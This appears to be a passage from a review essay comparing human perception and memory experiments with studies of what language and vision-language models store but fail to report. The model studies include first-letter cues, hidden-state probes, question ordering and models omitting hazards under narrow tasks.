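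The traditional explanation is unconscious vision, in which enough visual information gets around the damage to guide a guess but none of it reaches experience. Sceptics suggest that some conscious vision remains, but that it is so faint or strange that patients don't call it seeing. One of these sceptics is Ian Phillips, who led the inattentional blindness study and took part in the debate over Sperling's letters. On their account, patients say "no" partly because they apply a strict criterion for seeing, and they do better in forced choice because they no longer have to decide whether the experience counts as sight.

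One could test this by comparing the patient's d′ in the two tasks. If the criterion fully explains the patient's reports, d′ should be the same in both once the analysis allows for forced choice being easier. A higher d′ in forced choice would suggest that the criterion is not the full explanation. But Nartker and colleagues note that a criterion that shifts from trial to trial lowers the measured d′ in tasks that show one stimulus at a time. A patient who keeps changing their mind about what counts as seeing could therefore have a higher measured d′ in forced choice without any unconscious vision.

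The dispute remains open, and it's unclear how much it bears on healthy people. Nartker and colleagues argue that when people deliberately answer a question about a stimulus, we should presume they are conscious of it unless we have good reason to think otherwise. Brain damage might be such a reason, but it's harder to think of one for a healthy person who was comparing the arms of a cross when the stimulus appeared.

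### Comparing direct and indirect measures

Experimenters can measure perception directly, by asking people about a stimulus, or indirectly, by looking for its effect on something else. Moore and Egeth (1997), for instance, asked people to compare the lengths of two lines on a background of dots. Some of the dots formed a pattern that makes one line look longer, and it affected people's judgements even when they couldn't report the pattern. This suggests but doesn't prove that they perceived the pattern without being aware of it.

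That conclusion requires the direct measure to be exhaustive, meaning it detects everything the person was aware of. The question "Did you notice anything unusual?" is far from exhaustive. Someone may have seen a line without thinking it unusual, or noticed its tilt but been asked about its colour.

The direct measure must also be at least as sensitive as the indirect one. If people answer one question from memory, but the indirect effect is averaged over many people or trials, the effect may show up only because it was measured better. Another disadvantage of the yes/no question is that, unlike a choice between left and right, the answer depends on how sure people must be before they say yes.

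Both measures must concern the same information as well. The slant of a few dots near the ends of the lines might be enough to change a judgement of length, whereas reporting the pattern requires putting all the dots together. People could have been aware of the slant and never have seen the pattern. (The same conditions apply when a language model overlooks a hazard but answers a narrower question about it correctly.)

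Even a good direct measure can mislead, because of regression to the mean, if researchers use it to pick out "unaware" people afterwards. Suppose 1,000 people are all slightly aware of a faint shape, and each has a 60% chance of answering any two-choice question about it correctly. An experimenter gives everyone ten questions and classes those with five or fewer correct answers as unaware. About 367 people will fall into this group by bad luck, with an average score of 44%. On a second test they will score about 60%, like everyone else, so they will seem to have perceived the shape without awareness.

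Inattentional blindness experiments are particularly exposed to this problem because they sort people by a single answer. If evidence varies between people, some who say no will have been just below their criterion, and they should do better than chance when asked to guess. The 63.6% in experiment 1 is therefore not evidence of unconscious perception, though it is still evidence that people had information they didn't report. Excluding participants selectively can cause the opposite error. The first reviewer suggested removing the 14 people who were confident they had noticed nothing but then confidently chose the correct side. That would keep the four who confidently chose the wrong side, which would lower the group's score regardless of what people had perceived. It would be fairer to remove all 18.

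Some researchers avoid asking for a report while the stimulus is present, because reporting requires memory, a decision and a movement, and brain activity from any of these could be mistaken for activity that underlies awareness. In one no-report design, experimenters show a participant's two eyes patterns that drift in different directions. People usually see one pattern at a time, and their reflexive eye movements tend to follow the one they currently see, so experimenters can track the switches without asking. But experimenters can interpret the eye movements only because earlier participants reported what they saw.

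Recordings of brain activity during inattentional blindness have a similar limitation. Nartker and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which unexpected line patterns produced the same electrical response in people who noticed them and people who didn't. In another experiment, brain activity showed no detectable difference between unnoticed words and unnoticed strings of meaningless letters. The first result shows that the visual system registered the patterns in both groups, but not whether the people who reported nothing processed them unconsciously or saw them faintly or only for a moment.

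## Cues that recover facts and words a model fails to produce

Sperling's observers and the people who missed the gorilla failed to report something they had just seen. People also fail to produce words and facts they learned years ago. A language model is in a similar position when someone asks it a factual question and nothing in the prompt helps. If the model has the answer, it is in the weights, the numbers set during training that don't change between prompts.

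### Available but not accessible

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, had people learn lists of 12, 24 or 48 words that belonged to named categories. People recalled more words when given the category names as cues, especially if the list was long and each category had few words. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words people couldn't recall without cues were still in memory, and described those words as available but not accessible.

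The best-known example is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which someone can't quite recall a familiar word. Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon*, produced several hundred of these states by reading people definitions of rare words. Before the word came to them, people knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and where the stress fell. The closer they were to recalling it, the more accurate this partial knowledge was.

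Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, stress that psychologists treat the tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling that one can or will remember something. Researchers cannot assume that a model has such a feeling or would report it accurately, but they can test whether a model that fails to produce a word will produce it after a small hint.

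### A first letter after 21 failures

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word each one described. The largest model had first reworded the definitions so that no model could match them to memorised dictionary entries, and had listed any synonyms that should count as correct.

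Each model got 21 attempts at each word. In one it always picked the highest-scoring token, and in the other 20 it picked tokens partly at random. An item counted as a failure only if no attempt gave an acceptable answer. Even this doesn't prove that the model could never produce the word, since a word that comes up 10% of the time will be missing from all 20 random attempts about 12% of the time. Depending on the model, 15 to 29% of the English words and 57 to 72% of the Chinese ones were failures. (The Chinese set was harder by design.)

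Xia and colleagues then had the models pick the word from four options, shown in four different orders. They counted a word as recognised if the model chose correctly in at least three orders, and as unrecognised if it did so in at most one. Among the words the models had failed to produce, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

One definition described the belief that a country should run its foreign relations without consulting others. The largest model answered "isolationism" all 21 times, yet it chose "unilateralism" from the four options in every order they were presented. It produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts when told that the word began with "u", in none of 20 new attempts without the letter, and in none when given a wrong letter.

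Most cases were less clear-cut. These are the shares of failed words that the models produced at least once when they tried again:

| Second round of attempts | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter (English) or character (Chinese) | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Gain from the correct cue over no cue | 50.3 points | 29.8 points |

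(The gains come from unrounded rates, and the wrong-cue rates include one extra attempt.)

Some of the original failures were bad luck, so Xia and colleagues use a run without a cue, which they call a matched retry, to account for regression to the mean. Without the retry, the English gain would have appeared to be 61.6 points.

The wrong letter shows that only a correct hint helps. Its low score is otherwise unsurprising, because a model that follows the hint "b" can't answer "unilateralism". The retry is therefore the better baseline, though an imperfect one. The letter "u" also rules out "isolationism", which the retry doesn't, so some of the gain may come from eliminating a wrong answer. A run that only rejected the first answer could measure this.

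The gain doesn't seem to come from ambiguous definitions either. Three people checked the English failures by hand and judged by majority vote that 330 of the 640 definitions fitted only one word. The gain was 50.5 points on those and 50.1 on the rest.

### Why recognition alone proves little

A model can pass a four-option test by working out which word best fits the definition, even if it would never have connected that word with the definition by itself. To test how well this works, Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word with a decoy, a real word that nearly fit the definition. Four of the models consistently chose the decoy on 28 to 41% of items. With the correct word restored, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. But the correct word also fits the definition better, so this margin is at most an upper limit on what recognition adds.

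The same problem appeared when Xia and colleagues tried to make the test harder. They added 500 rarer English words, expecting more recognition failures, but the models did better. The wrong options now came from more distant subjects, so the models could rule them out without knowing the rare word. When the wrong options were instead the words whose definitions overlapped most with the one shown, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised failures fell to 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese. When the models also had to define the word correctly, the ratios fell to 3.9 and 1.7 in the four models that took both tests. Under the strictest count, the Chinese ratio fell below 1.

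Failing to recognise a word doesn't show that a model lacks it, either. Given the correct first letter, models recovered 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise, compared with 63% of those they had recognised. People can show the same pattern. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they could recall them perfectly twice. They then failed to identify about 10% of the second words in a recognition test, apparently because the first word of each pair was a better cue than the word itself.

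### Retrieval or constrained search

Unlike Sperling's tones, a first-letter cue gives away part of the answer, so we need to know how well a model could guess the word from the letter and definition alone.

To test whether the models were simply assembling plausible strings of letters, Xia and colleagues wrote definitions in the same format for invented words. Given the first letter, the models produced the invented word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they were not doing this.

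When given the first letter of a decoy instead of the correct word's, the models produced the decoy on 14 to 21% of the English items. The correct letter led them to produce the correct word on 53 to 73% of the same items. When both were scored the same way, the correct word was still two to three times as likely as the decoy to appear in English, and 1.6 to 2 times as likely in Chinese.

Two explanations are consistent with these results. The model may have the word linked to the definition but fail to retrieve it until the letter helps. Or it may run what Xia and colleagues call a constrained search, going through the words it knows for one that starts with "u" and fits the definition, much as someone solves a crossword clue. The search explanation also predicts that invented words will almost never appear, because the prompt asks for a real word, and that decoys will do worse, because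 they fit less well.

The best evidence against a pure search comes from decoys that fit the definition about as well as the correct word. In English, the models produced the correct word on 62% of these items and the decoy on 33%, but this rests on only 44 definitions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the difference was about one point. Xia and colleagues also tested whether the cue helps more when fewer English words share the first letter, as it should if the letter only narrows a search. The models recovered 65% of words with the rarest third of initials and 56% with the most common third, a small difference in the expected direction, but the trend could be due to chance.

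So we still can't tell the two explanations apart. Even if the model found "unilateralism" by searching, it must have had the word and a good idea of what it means. The result therefore shows that the model doesn't lack the vocabulary, but leaves open whether "unilateralism" was already active inside the model while it was answering "isolationism."

The comparison with the human tip-of-the-tongue (TOT) state does not hold for models' reports of their own failures. Xia and colleagues let the models reply "TOT" if they felt they knew a word but couldn't retrieve it. In English, each of the six models used this reply between 10 and 1,142 times, and they were no more likely to use it for words they recognised than for words they didn't. Disagreement among the 20 sampled answers predicted failure better, and it can be measured without asking the model about itself.

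### Facts that models store but can't recall

The letter cue recovered only 2% of the recognised failures on a set of 300 capitals, chemical elements and multiplication problems. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a much larger cue, the passage in which a fact probably first appeared in the model's training. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

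Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model had encoded facts such as that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. They gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they put a question after the passage. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either version were correct.

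To test recall, Calderon and colleagues removed the passage and asked the model for the band's bassist in two questions and for the bassist's band in two others. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly. They then repeated the questions with thinking, meaning the model wrote intermediate text before it answered.

| Model | Facts encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
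| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

(The last three columns cover encoded facts only.)

The strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested had encoded over 95% of the facts, so most of these models' errors were failures of recall. The smallest models mostly lacked the facts. The researchers conclude that strong models would gain more from better access to the facts they already store than from storing more.

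That may be right, but their rules make the gap look larger than it is. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes four out of four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing any one test, with or without the passage, and its errors were independent, it would count as encoding 99% of facts but knowing only 66%, even though the passage made no difference. The same arithmetic can exaggerate how much rarity affects recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% from obscure ones, and it recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively. A slightly lower chance of passing each test on obscure facts would also widen the gap in recall more than the gap in encoding.

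Real errors aren't independent, and the encoding test does help predict which facts thinking can recover. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and at most 20% of those that weren't encoded. A fairer estimate of the gap would compare answers to the same question with and without the passage.

The passage might also help a strong model guess the bassist, because it names the other band members, the city and the year. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that nobody could guess from the context, and turned thinking off in the encoding test to discourage inference. A good control would use similar passages about events after the model's training, where any correct answer would have to be a guess.

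Calderon and colleagues also found that most models did worse when a question reversed the order of the original text. GPT-5 got 82.9% of encoded facts right in the original direction and 74% in reverse. This disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions, so they argue that the models had stored the link in both directions. The decoy results are a reason for caution, since picking "Love and Money" from four bands is much easier than recalling it.

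### Thinking as a cue the model writes itself

Thinking helps with questions like these even though they need no reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two causes in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is more computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with thinking off. A single "Let me think" helped less.

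Thinking also helps recall because related facts act as cues. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed the statement that gave the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking off. The model then answered correctly. When they used filler of similar length instead of the facts, it named the seventh king.

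Such cues can also be wrong. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

Models don't necessarily write the best cues for themselves by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recalled facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. So a wrong answer after thinking is still weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

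### High-ranked answers that the model doesn't give

One can also look for the answer among the model's near misses. A model asked for the capital of Washington state might say "Seattle" while giving "Olympia" the second-highest score. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, propose a measure of this called Hits@k:

Hits@k = questions with a correct token among the k highest-scoring tokens ÷ all questions

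For one model with 8 billion parameters, they report a Hits@1 of 17.2% and a Hits@5 of 57.9% on questions drawn from Wikipedia data. (In their detailed results, the same model's Hits@5 is between 37% and 48%, depending on how popular the subject was.) They take the gap between Hits@1 and Hits@5 as evidence that the model stores knowledge it doesn't express.

Much of the gap between Hits@k and accuracy could come from good guessing. Suppose a model has learned the names of the 50 US state capitals but has no idea which belongs to which state. When asked for any state's capital, it gives those 50 names the highest scores. If each name is one token, its Hits@50 is 100% and its accuracy is 2%. Tao and colleagues argue that the gap appears across subjects and that Hits@k ranks models differently from accuracy, but a measure that rewarded guessing would also produce both results.

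Their scoring makes this worse because a token counts as correct if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "ing" would count as a hit for "Washington". With k set to 100, the smallest model scored 75.3% on questions about popular subjects, although it answered only 1.2% of them correctly.

The missing control could check how often the 100 highest-scoring tokens for each question contain the answer to a different question of the same type. If "Olympia" ranks just as high when the question is about Oregon, its rank is not evidence that the model links it to Washington. A higher rank for Washington would show that the model has some information linking the two, though not enough to say it knows the capital.

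Tao and colleagues' prompt told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, so some models may have said it even when they had the answer. To test this more directly, the researchers blocked "unsure" and other empty replies, took the highest-scoring remaining token and let the model continue from there. On the popular subjects, this raised accuracy from 11.2% to 23.0% in the model that gained most. The smallest model rose from 1.2% to 2.4%, still far below 75.3%. A strict criterion therefore hides some correct answers, but far fewer than Hits@k suggests.

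### What a cue can establish from behaviour alone

In one way, a model is a better subject for these tests than a person. A person may remember a word on the second try because the first got them thinking about it. A model's weights don't change between attempts, and the tester can start each attempt from a clean prompt. Whatever a cue adds to the answer must therefore come from the weights or the cue itself, so the tester only has to work out how much the cue could have contributed.

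A word's first letter provides little information about the word. In the study by Xia and colleagues, a typical English target shared its initial with about 1,500 other words, so someone who knew only the letter and made 20 different guesses would be right a little over 1% of the time. Given the letter, the models succeeded on 61.6% of their earlier failures. Almost all of the difference had to come from what they had learned about words and their meanings. A whole Wikipedia passage provides far more information, and its contribution is much harder to account for, so success with a passage is weaker evidence that the model already knew any single fact.

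One successful cue is enough to show that a model has a piece of information, but even several failed cues don't show that the model lacks it. The first letter left more than a third of the English words unrecovered, and another hint might have recovered some of them, as the first word of each pair did for Tulving's learners.

Behaviour also can't show what happened inside the model during the failed attempt. The weights may contain everything needed to produce "unilateralism" even if that word was never represented in the hidden states that led to "isolationism". Researchers have used probes to look for hidden factual knowledge of this kind, but probes require access to the model's internals. Outside testers can run the letter test on commercial models too, because it only involves sending prompts and reading answers.

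## Cues for information in the prompt or image

A first-letter cue tests what a model learned in training, so the tester can't be sure the model ever learned the answer. With a picture, the tester knows exactly what the model received. The cue can also be much closer to Sperling's tones, because it can indicate one part of the picture without revealing what is there.

### Questions about a picture that has gone

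Frontera Del Valle asked Qwen3-VL-4B for the colour of one of four coloured squares, identified by its position, such as the bottom centre. Nothing in the prompt had indicated beforehand which square it would be. With only the key-value cache to draw on, the model chose the right colour 85.0% of the time, about as often as with the picture in the prompt.

By Sperling's formula, 85.0% of four squares is 3.4 squares, or about 3.3 after a correction for guessing. The true figure is probably closer to four, because the model scored near 99% on shades it names consistently, and the test used shades some distance from those. The answer key also differed from the model's own colour names for 7 of the 24 test shades, so some sensible answers were marked wrong.

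A model that had stored the four colours but not their positions would be right only about a quarter of the time. The study also checks for this with a cue crossover. Suppose picture A has a blue square at the top left and a green one at the bottom right, and picture B is identical except that these two colours have changed places. For each question, the tester takes the model's score for "blue" and subtracts its score for "green". With made-up numbers, a model that knows where the colours are would behave like this:

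| Question about | "Blue" minus "green", picture A | "Blue" minus "green", picture B | Shift from A to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | +5 | −5 | −10 |
| Bottom right | −5 | +5 | +10 |
| A third square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both pictures contain the same colours, so a model that had stored only the colours would show no shift anywhere. Frontera Del Valle takes the difference between the first two shifts (20 in this example) and divides it by the spread of the model's scores so that conditions can be compared. The result, called the interaction, was 9.27 when the options were colour words. The corresponding figure for the untouched third square stayed between −0.55 and 0.34 in every condition.

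### Answer formats that make a model look blind

Writing the six colours as angles on a colour wheel, which had cut accuracy to 21.8%, also cut the interaction from 9.27 to 1.08. The picture came before the question, so the model's stored results for the picture were the same in both cases, and the whole loss must have arisen later. A cue crossover therefore needs an answer format that the model can use, and a small interaction doesn't show that the model failed to store where the colours were.

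The same thing happens with real photographs. Frontera Del Valle asked where a named object was in each of 200 photographs, with nine positions to choose from. Qwen3-VL-4B chose correctly 68.5% of the time when the options were English phrases such as "top-left", and 20.0% when they were pixel coordinates. Random guessing would give 11.1%. The prompt gave the image size and explained the axes, and in both versions the model only had to reply with a number from 1 to 9.

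Which format works depends on the model:

| Model | Place names | Coordinates from 0 to 999 | Pixel coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini (Flash, September 2026) | 94.5% | 94.0% | 79.0% |

The two Qwen models tie on place names, but each far outperforms the other in the coordinate system that its developers say they trained it on. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score of 5.0% is below chance, but it had evidently located the object and misread the units. On 53.0% of trials, it chose the option whose numbers would have been nearest to the object if they had been pixels, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Frontera Del Valle thought of this test only after seeing the low score.

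Adding names to the options improved Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy in bad formats. Place names raised it from 20.0% to 39.0% with pixel coordinates, and colour words raised it from 21.8% to 77.5% with colour-wheel angles. To test whether the model had started to use the coordinates, Frontera Del Valle gave every option the wrong name, so the correct coordinate and the correct name belonged to different options. The model could choose either of those options or neither.

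| Options for Qwen3-VL-4B | Followed the name | Followed the coordinate | Expected if it ignored the coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour-wheel angles | 75.1% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Pixels, photographs | 25.0% | 16.0% | 9.4% |
| 0 to 999, photographs | 14.0% | 45.0% | 10.8% |

The last column assumes that the answers that didn't follow the name were spread evenly over the other options. Frontera Del Valle instead compares the 5.1% with the 16.7% expected from guessing, and concludes that the model actively avoids the correct angle. That seems to be a mistake. If the model picks the named option 75.1% of the time, an even split of the remaining answers gives each of the other five about 5%, so 5.1% is what one would see if the model ignored the angles. On either reading, the model answered from the added colour words instead of using them to interpret the angles.

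The test shows whether a model uses a format, but not how accurate the model will be with it. Frontera Del Valle used the test to predict that grid references such as A1 and positions given as percentages would both score below 20.0%, but they scored 31.0% and 23.0%.

Coordinates seemed to lower accuracy much less in the question than in the options. When the question asked which of six objects was at a given position, accuracy was 92.5% with pixel coordinates and 96.0% with place names. However, a model could often answer just from what is in the photograph, since in the published example the options alongside a microwave include a kite and a baseball glove. With the coloured squares, where the position matters more, pixel coordinates in the question lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 76.7%.

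The scoring program can also make a model seem unable to see. One model seemed to be guessing the colours because it answered "Green" with a capital letter and the program accepted only "green". Another returned nothing because it had used all eight of its permitted tokens on reasoning. Frontera Del Valle found five such errors, all by reading the models' output.

### Putting the question before the picture

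In these experiments the picture always came before the question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, by Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), shows that most models do worse when the question comes first, even though the image positions can then draw on it. The main test, NaturalBench, has groups of four picture-and-question pairs, and a group counts as correct only if all four answers are right, so guessing would score about 6%.

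| Model | Question first | Question last | Question on both sides | Picture and question both given twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% | 19.1% | 27.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.0% | takes only one picture |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 22.6% | 25.3% | 25.5% |

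(LLaVA scored zero with the question first because it answered "Yes" to everything.) Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, independently found the same loss, with gaps of 6 to 26 points across three models and three other benchmarks.

Placing the question before the picture changes how the model represents the picture. Abhinandan and colleagues compared the hidden states at the image positions with those for the picture alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.86 with the question first and 0.91 with the question last. A later question can't affect these states, so the 0.91 is below 1 because of a standard system message before the picture. They also translated the states into words. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, image positions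 that had given "boy" and "running" gave "ahead" and "chase" instead.

Abhinandan and colleagues describe this as better perception, which may overstate the result, because the new words could have come from the question. In a check on one photograph, two different questions also changed the image states in nearly the same way, and only about 5% of the change was specific to the question.

An experiment on 250 yes-or-no items tested what the answer depends on by blocking the final position in Qwen3-VL-8B from attending directly to the question or to the picture. Blocking whichever came last lowered accuracy, by 5.6 points for the question and 9.6 points for the picture, while blocking whichever came first made no difference. Blocking the same amount of random text had almost no effect in either order.

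This fits how a transformer works. When the question comes last, its positions can collect the relevant information from the picture and pass it to the final position. When the question comes first, its positions contain nothing about the picture, so the final position has to rely on the image positions. But accuracy on these 250 items was almost the same for the two orders (57.6% and 58.8%), so the experiment shows which route the information takes but not how much the route explains the larger losses elsewhere.

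Asking the question both before and after the image gives better evidence that the failure is in the readout. The second copy comes too late to affect the image positions, so their hidden states are the same as when the question comes only first, but Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rises from 27.0% to 35.0%. Even if the first question changed those states, they still held most of the information needed for the answers. The argument is weaker for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which recovered only about half of the accuracy it had lost. Perhaps the early question does disturb the image states in that model.

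The second copy has to be the actual question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a short reminder in the same place gave only 29.2%, and extra copies of the picture without a later question gave about 28%.

Asking the question twice is not clearly better than asking it once at the end. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 31.8% to 37.5% on Winoground, a test with pairs of easily confused pictures and captions, but slightly lowered its score on open-ended questions, from 83.4% to 82.1%. Giving both the picture and the question twice did best on both tests, but it nearly doubles the length of the prompt.

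For Gemma-3-27B alone, the order of picture and question made no significant difference. It is the largest of the five models and the only one whose image positions can attend to later positions in the same picture. Either difference could be the reason, and the study can't separate their effects. Gemma still did slightly better when the question appeared both before and after the picture.

Giving the question in advance also helps a transformer less than it helps a system with limited memory. *When Less Memory Helps* (Park and Yang, 2026) trained one small transformer and one small recurrent model to recall one item from a list of up to 1,024 random pairs, sometimes with a cue before the list that named the item. The transformer recalled everything with or without the cue. The recurrent model, which has to fit the whole list into a fixed-size memory, recalled 95% of items from the longest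 lists with the cue and 7.5% without it. Even in recurrent models, the cue may not work as an instruction. In a larger recurrent model trained on ordinary text, a cue to remember a person's details raised recall by 46 points, and a cue to ignore them raised it by 35.

### Directing attention inside the model

A tester can also point to part of a picture without using words, by cutting out the relevant region, enlarging it and adding it to the prompt. People often do this to help a model notice a small detail. Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026) found in *InCue* that little of the gain comes from the extra detail in the enlarged version. On a test about small details, the model scored only 0.5 points higher with crops from the original image than with crops from the reduced version it had already received.

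They then left out the enlarging as well, and simply added a second copy of the image tokens for the relevant region. This raised accuracy by 12.1 points in one model, whereas copying the same number of tokens from the whole picture added 2.3. The copied tokens contain nothing new, so most of their benefit must come from making the region more prominent. Like Sperling's tones, they indicate where to look. (Wu and colleagues knew where the answer was, so this doesn't show that the model could have found the region unaided.)

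InCue has to find the region from the model's own computations. It measures how much the text positions attend to each image token, and how strongly a small change to that token would affect the model's uncertainty about the answer. It multiplies the two to get a map that is high only where both are high, and boosts the part of the picture with the highest total. Finally, it adjusts the image tokens in about six small steps so that attention moves towards the chosen places. The model's weights don't change, and the method never uses the correct answer.

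On the small-details test, InCue raised InternVL3-8B's score from 70.7% to 79.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 79.1% to 82.7%. These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the best setting and number of steps for each model. With fixed settings, the average gain was 2.2 points. On eight more general tests, where small details matter less, the average gain was 1.3 points.

InCue provides less direct evidence of latent knowledge than the copied tokens because it alters the representation of the picture. But it increased attention by 9.5 to 15.1% to the regions that people had marked as relevant, without access to those marks. When an object was extremely small, moving attention to it barely helped, presumably because the image tokens had already lost the detail. In other failures, the model gave the usual answer, such as that a fire hydrant is red, much like the models that called a blue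 banana yellow.

### Whole and partial report in models

No published experiment appears to compare whole and partial report in a language model as Sperling did in people. Frontera Del Valle asked about one square at a time and never had the model list all four. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026) gives models a different human memory test, the n-back task, in which they say whether the current item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier.

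In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the whole-report half. They asked models to write out the colour of every cell in a grid, using a number for each colour. With three colours, Qwen3-VL-8B got 99.8% of cells right on 3 × 3 grids, 69.6% on 6 × 6 and 40.0% on 9 × 9, where guessing would give 33%. Gemini 3 Pro copied every 12 × 12 grid perfectly but only 47.3% of the 20 × 20 ones. In the smaller open models, accuracy mostly fell as the answer went on, which suggests that they lost their place while writing. Probes on the vision encoders recovered far more of the grid than the answers contained. But *Grid2Matrix* didn't test questions about a single cell, so it can't show whether a cue would have helped the models report more.

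Suppose Qwen3-VL-8B got 80% right when asked about one random cell of a 9 × 9 grid. After a correction for guessing, about 57 of the 81 cells would be available, compared with about 8 in the full transcription. This gap would be similar to the one Sperling found. If the model got only 40% right on single cells too, the length of the answer could not be the main problem.

Such an experiment would need a cue that the model can follow. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give the row and column of a marked cell on a board. A related model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, was right 23.3% of the time, and 75.4% of the time when the rows and columns were numbered along the edge. GPT-6.1, a much stronger model, scored 89.7% without the numbers and 97.9% with them. A question about "row 5, column 7" might therefore fail because the model can't find the cell, even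 if it has stored the colour. The pictures should have numbered edges in both conditions, and the cue should come after the picture.

The tester could then ask about all 81 cells separately, returning to the same cache for each question so that no answer affects the next. Sperling, by contrast, had to estimate what was available from a single row.

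## Hazards that models leave out when given a narrow task

A question about one part of a scene also implies that the rest isn't wanted. Leaving out the rest is harmless with coloured squares, but harmful when a doctor asks about a spot on a patient's lung and the same scan shows that the lung has collapsed. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested how often models leave out such dangers.

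### The inattentional gap

Shin gave models the same material with an open instruction to report everything important and with a narrow task. The inattentional gap compares the two:

gap = share of hazards reported under the open instruction − share reported under the narrow task

The calculation includes only hazards that the model reports under the open instruction, so it leaves out anything the model can't report at all. For example, Shin added a yellow star to 24 chest images. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the star in 19 of them when asked to describe everything, and in 12 of those 19 when asked to count pairs of ribs. Its gap is therefore 1 − 12/19, or 0.37. (These counts follow from the published rates and significance test. Shin's headline figures subtract the rates for all the images, which gives 0.29 here.)

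The main experiment used written descriptions of scans. Each of its 64 scenarios included a lung nodule (a small spot that might be cancer) and an urgent finding such as a collapsed lung. The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The exclusive instruction told the model to report only the nodule. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, and with it all four models reported nearly every urgent finding.

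| Model | Urgent finding, focused instruction | Urgent finding, exclusive instruction | Star, counting ribs | Star, open description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | 50% | 79% |

GPT-4o's gap under the focused instruction was about 0.92. The gap was smaller in 36 driving scenarios, where the model had to report on the vehicle ahead while something else, such as a child entering the road, posed a danger. Models mentioned the danger 58 to 97% of the time under a focused instruction and 8 to 33% under an exclusive one. Shin thinks the gap was smaller because the driving hazards were more conspicuous, but the two sets of scenarios differ in many other ways.

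Shin also varied how many questions the model had to answer about the nodule. With one question, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never included the urgent finding. With three, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the finding 88% of the time. The extra questions gave no information about a collapsed lung, so Haiku must have been able to report it when asked only one question. The OpenAI models never mentioned the finding, even in longer answers.

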